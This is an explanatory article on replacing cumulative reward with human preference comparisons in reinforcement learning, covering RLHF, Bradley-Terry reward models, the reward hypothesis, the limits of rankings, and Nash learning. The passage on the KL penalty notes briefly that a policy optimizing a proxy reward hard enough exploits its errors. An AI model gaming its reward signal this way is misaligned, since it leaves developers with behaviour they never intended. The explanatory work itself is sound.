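# Can human preference comparisons replace cumulative reward in reinforcement learning?

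## What return and preference comparison mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a reward, which is a number that grades the action, and shifts its behavior toward actions that earn higher rewards. The textbook goal is to maximize the total reward over a whole attempt.

For many tasks, nobody can write a rule that assigns rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No formula picks the better one, but a reader can still have a favorite. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments like this. It became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT, and developers of leading language models have used it extensively since. These judgments are called *preference comparisons*. Each one is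 a judgment that one of two attempts is better than the other, not a sum of rewards.

### States, actions and returns

A toy task with three steps is enough to define the terms. The learner earns a reward of 1 for each step it does well and 0 for each step it does badly.

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. In the toy task, it consists of which step comes next and how the earlier ones went. The *action* $a_t$ is what the learner does in that state. A *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. When the learner is a language model, the model is the policy. Each action receives a *reward* $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, a single number for that step.

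A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ is one complete attempt, and the *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in it, here 3. The *return* is the cumulative reward of the trajectory:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

The *discount* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the return in the toy task is the number of steps done well, so an attempt that goes well, badly, well has return 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same attempt has return $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, while badly, well, well has return 1.71. From here on, $\gamma = 1$, which is also the usual setting for language models.

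This formula does not require a nonzero reward at every step. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward may be zero except in particular states, such as the last. A reward given only in the last state, called a *terminal reward*, still produces a return, with a single nonzero term. If the toy task gave no reward for the first two steps and the full count after the third, every attempt would have the same return as before.

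Learning algorithms also need to know how good things look partway through. The *value function* is the expected return from a state onward under a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{H} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, s_t\right]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$ is the same expectation when the first action is fixed to be $a_t$. The *advantage*, $A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. In the toy task, a policy that flips a fair coin at each step has a value of 1.5 at the start. Doing the first step well earns 1, and the other two steps have an expected total of 1, so $Q = 2$ and the advantage is $+0.5$. Doing the first step badly has an advantage of $-0.5$.

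Reinforcement learning in the classical sense looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]$. The coin-flipper scores 1.5 and a perfect policy scores 3. (Whether every goal worth having can take the form of such a sum is open to doubt.)

### From comparisons to a policy

The standard RLHF pipeline starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and has three steps.

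The developers first collect comparisons from labelers, who read a prompt and two or more answers and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method later models followed, Lambert reports about 33,000 prompts at this stage, with labelers ranking four to nine answers to each. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

Next they fit a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict a score for an answer. Since the labelers never wrote down any scores, something has to connect scores to choices, and that something is nearly always the *Bradley–Terry model*. It takes the probability of preferring A to B to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores. With returns as the scores:

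$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big)$$

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by modeling a noisy judge. Each option has a true utility, which the judge perceives with a random error added. The judge then picks the option with the higher perceived utility. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities match the logistic formula exactly.

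Suppose two attempts at the toy task have returns 2 and 1. The formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the judge prefers the better attempt about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% when the returns differ by 2 and 95% when they differ by 3. When the returns are equal, the judge prefers each attempt 50% of the time.

These percentages depend on the unit of reward. A reward of 2 instead of 1 for each step done well would not change the best policy in the toy task, but it would raise the 73% to 88%. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a score gap therefore represents how consistently people choose one attempt over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better that attempt is.

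Training the reward model $r_\theta$ means adjusting it until the choices that people actually made look probable. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

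The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward function that best fits a set of preferences is generally not unique unless the reward of one reference action is fixed. In the toy task, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 fit exactly as well as 10, 11, 12 and 13. This doesn't affect the ranking of attempts at one task, but it makes scores harder to compare across tasks. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, and a 5 on one prompt against a 3 on another is weak evidence about which answer was better.

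Last comes the optimization of the policy against the reward model. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

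where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to home. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that optimizes a proxy hard enough ends up exploiting its errors. Kaufmann and colleagues locate part of the trouble in a switch of purpose: the reward model learns to reproduce comparisons, and then serves as a training target for an agent, which can produce suboptimal policies.

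In games and robotics, researchers usually alternate between fitting a reward model and training the policy, collecting new comparisons in each round. Some methods for language models, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### One choice or many

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The definitions above can apply to this process in two ways.

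One formulation treats the whole answer as a single action. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the score is the reward. The episode ends after that action, so $H = 1$. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem. Lambert describes it as the usual setup for RLHF, in which the answer to one prompt does not determine the next prompt.

The other treats each token as an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition just appends that token to the text. A 500-token answer then has a horizon of 500.

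The score in the Bradley–Terry formula depends on whether we use the bandit or the token version. In the bandit version, each answer has one score, $r(x, y)$. In the token version, the score is a sum of token rewards, $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, and it makes sense to ask what a single token contributed only in this version. The toy task has eight possible actions when treated as a bandit, one for each pattern of well and badly. One action has a return of 0, three have a return of 1, three have a return of 2 and one has a return of 3. When treated as a sequence, the task has two possible actions at each of three steps, and a reward at each step.

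Adopting the token version does not create token-level data. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that the labels record only that one complete sequence beat another, and that the whole-sequence preference model does not cover partial ones. Rafailov and colleagues find an "interesting contradiction" in common practice. Developers learn the reward as if the problem were a bandit and apply it at the last token, but the value function and the optimization work token by token. The algorithm therefore has to propagate the final score back to each token.

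### Who judges, in what form, and when

The usual preference signal differs from the usual classical reward in three ways. A person provides it, rather than a rule or a check of the result. It ranks attempts without scoring them, and it comes at the end instead of after each step.

Human judgment and pairwise comparison can be used separately. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward signals for language models, treats three dimensions as separate: the source of the feedback, whether scoring covers one response or a pair, and whether it covers the outcome or the process. Existing methods combine them fairly freely. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study that used human judgment without pairwise comparison. People rated clips of behavior, and the researchers fitted a reward function to each person's ratings and trained agents on it. Lambert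 describes work that uses comparisons without human preferences, training an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

| Signal | Who judges | Form | When | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while a pole stays balanced on a cart | Rule | Number | Each step | Lambert |
| Standard RLHF | Person | Comparison | End | Lambert |
| Ratings of clips | Person | Number | End of clip | *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* |
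| Preferences between single actions | Person | Comparison | Each step | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Accuracy rules for final answers | Check | Number | End | Wu |
| Correct solution paired with incorrect one | Check | Comparison | End | Lambert |

Feedback can range from a person's opinion to a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking the result against a known answer or a test suite. A language model acting as judge falls between the two because its judgments are automated but still subjective. One training run can also use both opinions and verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

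*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a number from a fixed interval assigned to one trajectory, and a comparison as a choice of one trajectory out of two. Ratings seem more informative, but a person has to keep the scale consistent from one trajectory to the next without a fixed reference point. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give and less prone to bias and inconsistency, though each label provides little information. The two forms overlap in practice, since labelers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points. Developers then usually discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred.

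A comparison also has no zero point. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer may be wrong, as long as it is better than the alternative. In the toy task, an attempt with return 1 beats an attempt with return 0, and this result is recorded the same way as a return of 3 beating a return of 2.

Feedback on the whole attempt or its final answer is called *outcome supervision*, and feedback on each intermediate step is called *process supervision*. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) says that outcome rewards are easy to implement but sparse, while process rewards suit reasoning tasks but are hard to define, and labeling every step by hand is expensive. Late feedback makes it hard to work out which steps were responsible for the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose the three steps of one attempt are good, good and bad, and those of another are bad, bad and good. The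 first attempt should be preferred because it is better on two of the three steps, but a preference between the whole attempts doesn't record that its third step was worse.

Most disputes over whether preferences can replace rewards mix up the three differences of timing, judge and form. The complaint that a preference label is too sparse to learn long tasks from is about timing, and it applies equally to a perfect answer checker that reports once at the end. The complaint that people reward confident nonsense is about the judge, and asking the same people for ratings would not fix it. Scores have no fixed level because of the form of the feedback, so the problem remains when a program supplies the comparisons. Changing one thing at a time in the toy task separates these issues. A checker that reports "2" after the third step differs from step-by-step rewards only in timing. If it reports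 only that this attempt beat one with return 1, the form has changed too. If a person who gets such comparisons right 73% of the time then replaces the checker, the judge has also changed.

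## Checking whether the goal can be written as a sum of rewards

The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated it in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) turned it into something a developer can check. The paper starts from preferences with no numbers attached and lists five conditions they must meet for a reward function to reproduce them. Four of the conditions come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

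The preferences have to cover probability distributions over trajectories, which decision theorists call *lotteries*, as well as single trajectories. A policy rarely produces the same trajectory every time, so preferring one policy to another means preferring one lottery to another.

### Four axioms give a score for each whole trajectory

*Completeness* means that the judge can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or liking both equally. *Transitivity* means that a judge who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

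*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A judge who refuses any risk of C, however tiny, violates this axiom.

*Independence* means that an outcome two gambles share with the same probability shouldn't affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

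Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ assigns each trajectory a number and lotteries are ranked by the expected value of $u$. The preferences determine $u$ except for its zero and unit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that starting from preferences has a practical advantage, because a developer can state preferences over outcomes without knowing how the environment works.

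Some ordinary training goals fail the test. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful assistant whose average harm is at most 1. Policy A has helpfulness 1 and harm 1, while policy B has helpfulness 3 and harm 2. The developer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If each policy is mixed evenly with a third that refuses every request and scores 0 on both measures, the mixture with A has helpfulness 0.5 and harm 0.5, and the mixture with B has 1.5 and 1. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can also violate continuity. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per unit of harm would satisfy the axioms but change the goal.

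People also violate these axioms in experiments, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal can be coherent even when the person pursuing it behaves incoherently. This reply is less reassuring in preference learning, where the labelers' choices are often the only evidence of the goal.

### The fifth axiom gives a reward for each step

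A utility for whole trajectories is not yet a useful sum of step rewards. It is always possible to force it into that form. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $h \cdot t$ the same history with one more step $t$ added. (Here $t$ stands for the step itself, not its number.) Then define the reward as the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These differences add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, apart from a constant. But the reward for each step now depends on the entire history, and computing it may require storing all of that history.

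Suppose the goal of the three-step toy task changes to doing *exactly two* steps well. Utility is then 1 if exactly two steps are good and 0 otherwise, which satisfies all four axioms. Doing the third step well should earn $+1$ after one good step and $-1$ after two. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, so it cannot assign both values.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, excludes such cases. Without discounting, it requires indifference between two gambles on a fair coin, built from a step $t$ and two possible continuations, A and B. In the first gamble, heads gives $t$ followed by A, and tails gives B alone. In the second, heads gives $t$ followed by B, and tails gives A alone. Each gamble includes A, B and $t$ with probability one half each, and only the pairing differs. Indifference between them therefore means that the step must be worth the same whatever follows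 it.

With discounting, putting $t$ first shrinks the difference between A and B by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the weights in the gambles change to match. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is now the continuation after $t$, and an empty trajectory has utility 0. Applied three times, the formula gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1) r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2) r(t_3)$. A constant $\gamma$ turns this into the usual discounted return. The preferences determine $\gamma$, so the discount is part of the goal, though engineers often treat it as a setting to tune.

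The exactly-two goal can't be written as a sum of rewards. After a good first step, "well, badly" is a better continuation than "well, well", but after a bad first step it is worse. In the formula, the first step can add a constant and shrink the difference between continuations, but it can't reverse their order.

The usual remedy is to put more information into the state. The exactly-two goal becomes an ordinary sum if the reward can depend on how many steps have gone well. A language model's state already contains all the text so far, so a reward that depends on the whole history is a function of state and action. Any goal for complete answers that satisfies the first four axioms can therefore be written as a sum of rewards, even if the only nonzero reward comes at the end. The fifth axiom doesn't prevent such a reward from existing for text generation, but a reward that may depend on everything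 written so far is harder to learn than one that depends on a single step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier reached related results in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) by adding increasingly strong conditions to the first four axioms.

| Added condition | Meaning | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any coherent ranking of lotteries | One number per whole trajectory |
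| Memorylessness | The past doesn't change which future is better | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$, with any positive multiplier $m(t)$ |
| Additivity | Each part can be improved separately | Plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the start and end states matter | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ |

Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if $\gamma(t)$ may exceed 1, and that additivity is equivalent to it with $\gamma(t) = 1$. Additivity, unlike memorylessness alone, implies that if one attempt has a better first half and a better second half than another, it is better overall. This is easy to test on a real task.

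A goal is path-oblivious when it depends only on the start and end states, so a judge needs to see only those states. This fits chess and tennis, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics or diving, where judges also score the movements. Even when a path-oblivious goal is fully specified, learning which steps produced the result is still hard.

These theorems also assume a particular relation between preferences over policies and preferences over outcomes. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain that Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if, from some point on, its outcomes are always better. Abel and Ho consider this choice natural but not the only option. If a goal may be any division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable, then every finite environment has some goal that no Markov reward can express. For example, a goal might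 accept a policy only if it would take a certain action in a state that it never reaches. Two policies can then behave identically even though only one is acceptable.

### What a ranking leaves out

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, but labelers usually compare single attempts. Even perfect answers to those comparisons give only a ranking. Suppose attempts A, B and C have returns of 10, 1 and 0 in one case, and 10, 9 and 0 in another. The ranking is the same in both, so no number of error-free comparisons between A, B and C can distinguish them. But an even gamble between A and C has an expected return of 5, which is higher than B's return in the first case and lower in the second.

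*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this problem with a small decision task. A safe action earns 0. A risky action is equally likely to lead to a loss of 10 or a win. As long as the win is worth more than 0, people who never make mistakes rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. But the risky action is the better choice only if the win is worth more than 10.

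The problem also affects language models, even though appending a token to a text is deterministic, because their prompts come from a distribution and training that improves one answer can worsen another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

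Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only such rankings can always select the best model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers can agree on the better answer to each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. The developers' comparison data are identical, so any algorithm gives both the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

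Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how large the loss can be. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining plus a rule that assigns a strategy to each query, and they assume the rule can't tell some queries apart. Suppose one strategy has to serve three queries. Strategy A has utilities of 1, 1 and 0, strategy B has 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C has 0.9 on every query. C is the best choice because its utilities total 2.7, against 2 for A. But A wins four of its six comparisons and C wins only three, so standard RLHF picks A. A dependable second-best strategy like C loses by small margins and wins by large ones, but every win counts the same.

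Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some goal for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons leave the result short of the best achievable one. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is the worst case, and the shortfall for typical goals may be smaller. Adding a small number of direct scores, proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies, keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. Labelers could supply these scores by flagging especially bad answers or marking how much better the preferred answer is.

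### Reading the gaps from people's mistakes

Real labelers make mistakes, and under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of those mistakes shows how far apart two scores are. If A beats B with probability $p$, the gap between their scores is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If A, B and C have returns of 10, 1 and 0, people choose B over C 73% of the time and A over B more than 99.9% of the time. If the returns are 10, 9 and 0, they choose B over C more than 99.9% of the time and A over B 73% of the time. The two cases therefore produce different data, whereas error-free comparisons couldn't separate them.

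*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that in RLHF, if people see everything relevant and choose according to this model, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a shared constant, and therefore the best policy.

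In practice, large reward gaps are hard to estimate from win rates. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 4.6, and 99.9% to about 6.9, so telling them apart means distinguishing one upset in 100 comparisons from one in 1,000. If 100 people compare the same pair, the chance of seeing no upset is 37% for the smaller gap and 90% for the larger. Preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to infer the gap from similar pairs.

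A win rate near 100% can also be a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same value.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected these amounts from five labelers for more than 25,000 pairs, and the labelers reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than making a plain comparison. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley–Terry model implies. In a test small enough for labelers to judge whole models, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

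With real data and full training, the method trained on the amounts labelers would pay produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, and the other method 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by those amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. That weighting favors the method trained on the amounts, and nobody actually paid anything. Still, the results fit the theory, since the two methods won about equally often but the first won more of the high-stakes cases.

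### What the error model assumes

We can recover gaps from mistakes only if we know how the chance of a mistake depends on the gap. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* how a wrong assumption can change the best policy. Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70% of the time and the worst 90.3% of the time, while the middle beats the worst 80% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight segments fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

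Now offer a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth about −0.02 under the logistic curve and +0.005 under the other, so the right choice depends on which curve describes the labelers. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, in which case both curves favor the certain outcome.)

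The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one curve applies to every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that labelers pay more attention to some differences than others, and models the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a careful judge would find, $\beta$ is how well the labeler can detect it, and $\eta$ is a bias toward one option, such as a liking for a familiar format. A gap of 1 that labelers detect fully and a gap of 4 that they detect at a quarter strength both produce a 73% win rate. A comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value or because the difference is hidden, and the choices alone don't reveal which. A fluent answer with a subtle error is a likely example of a hidden difference. (Judges may also respond to more than the rewards inside a clip, which is a separate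 problem.)

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose people choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. A majority prefers A in both of its pairs, but with 100 comparisons of each pair, A gets 107 wins and B gets 136, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. This happens if A's advantages are subtle and B's advantage over C is obvious. Xing proves that, in general, no algorithm can separate value, attention and bias using choices alone.

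### Cyclic preferences and Nash learning

Some sets of comparisons fit no scores. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared items. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds add up to 0.81, so A must beat C 69% of the time. If A beat C only 60% of the time, no Bradley–Terry scores would fit, even though the ranking would be consistent. If C usually beats A, no scores can even reproduce which item wins more often in each pair.

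A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses such an example to argue against giving every answer a single score.

In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, Xing found more cyclic inconsistency than sampling noise could explain. No set of scores can therefore fit the votes exactly, though an approximate ranking may still be useful. The voters may still have a consistent goal, since uneven attention to it can produce the same pattern.

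Munos and colleagues propose to drop the scores. Their method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains a model to predict the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. It then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players submit answers and the preferred answer wins, so it wins at least half the time against any other policy. For the three people above, it gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one group of people becomes slightly rarer, the equilibrium shifts slightly, whereas a policy that maximizes a fitted score can jump to giving a single answer every time.

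In training, the current policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. The reward is the predicted probability that the current policy's answer is preferred, minus one half and minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified version, which stores a separate probability for each answer, converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

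Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarization, with a language model as the judge. The best variant beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons, and self-play beat it in about 49%. The method and the baseline relied on different learned models, and Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't establish that either is superior.

Nash learning handles cyclic preferences, but it does not recover how much better one answer is than another. Its objective depends on how often an answer wins, so a near-certain win on spelling is worth as much as a near-certain win on medical advice. This objective can conflict with maximizing expected score even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In one example from Munos and colleagues, where the available policies are restricted, the policy with the highest expected score loses slightly more than half its comparisons to another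 policy. A developer therefore has little reason to switch to Nash learning to address rare, serious failures.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

When a score does exist, ordinary reinforcement learning may need very little modification. Wang and colleagues describe an interface that sits between the learning algorithm and the human judge and converts comparisons into numerical rewards. It works as follows:

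1. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far, and one fixed reference trajectory.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the remaining functions roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference.
3. If they agree, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, it has people compare the new trajectory with the reference many times, converts the win rate into a gap, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

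In the toy task, suppose the reference attempt has return 1 and a new attempt beats it 88% of the time. The interface outputs a reward of 2, so the new attempt has return 3. Measuring every reward relative to the same reference subtracts the same constant from every return, which doesn't change which policy is best.

Under the right conditions, the algorithm needs no more attempts at the task than it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, and not on how many attempts the algorithm makes. The conditions are demanding, though:

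- The curve that relates gaps to win rates must be known.
- Its slope must stay above some positive minimum over the whole range of possible gaps.
- The true reward function must be among the candidates.
- The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in the reward.

The slope condition raises the saturation problem again, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Its slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.045 at a gap of 3 and less than 0.0001 at a gap of 10. If returns can grow with the number of steps, the minimum slope can shrink exponentially with the horizon, and the bound on the number of human comparisons grows accordingly. Repeating a comparison also helps only if the errors in the answers are independent. Asking one person the same question 100 times won't produce independent errors, and 100 different people may not share a reward function.

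Wang and colleagues give another reduction for preferences that no set of scores can fit. It finds the same kind of equilibrium as Nash learning. The reduction is simplest when only the final state matters, as when someone judges a cleaning robot by how the kitchen looks afterwards. Two learners attempt the task separately, and a judge compares their final states. The winner receives a reward of 1 on the last step, and all other rewards are 0. Each learner then runs a standard type of algorithm designed for rewards that change between attempts, because the reward for a given final state depends on the other learner's final state.

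## Choosing what people compare: short clips or finished attempts

In games and robotics, developers more often ask judges to compare two short clips than two whole attempts. Clips are quick to watch, and they narrow down which steps the judge liked. But it's unclear whether the judge is rating only what the clip shows or also what they expect to happen next. For example, someone who watches two seconds of a car heading for a wall may rate the clip on the crash they expect.

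### The 2017 experiments with clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to neural networks and much harder tasks. The earlier work it built on had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

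For each pair, a person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model scored each step, and a clip's score was the sum of its step scores.

Most of the test tasks had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

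Results on seven Atari games, with about 5,500 labels each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score. An agent that explores at random seldom passes a car, but the labelers rewarded any progress toward passing one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

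Christiano and colleagues also looked at clip length. In the robotics tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips, and matching the clips' results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened. That is a sensible way to save labelers' time, but it assumes that people judge a short clip by the rewards inside it.

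### Three accounts of what a person judges

Take a clip of $k$ steps that starts in state $s_1$ and ends in state $s_{k+1}$. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare *regret* instead, meaning how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the value functions of an optimal policy. Then regret is

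$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Each term is the optimal advantage of an action with its sign reversed, so a clip without mistakes has a regret of 0 and any mistake makes it positive. If every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle cancel and regret becomes

$$V^*(s_1) - \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + V^*(s_{k+1})\Big)$$

This is the best return available at the start, minus the rewards collected and the best return still available at the end.

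Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, favor a third score, the *bootstrapped return*. It adds the judge's own estimate $V$ of what will follow the clip:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + V(s_{k+1})$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first clip, the car starts safe and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the second, the car starts about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash, −1 for a scrape and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the crash is unavoidable by the end of the first clip, and that a scrape was the best possible result in the second.

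| Score | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 − 100 = −100 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Under partial return, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of judges prefer the car that is about to crash, but under the other two scores it predicts that almost none do.

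Unlike bootstrapped return, regret adjusts for how good or bad the situation was when the clip began. A clip of uneventful driving and the clip of the narrow escape both have a regret of 0, since neither driver made a mistake. The bootstrapped return is 0 for the uneventful clip but −1 for the escape, which is penalized for trouble that began before the clip.

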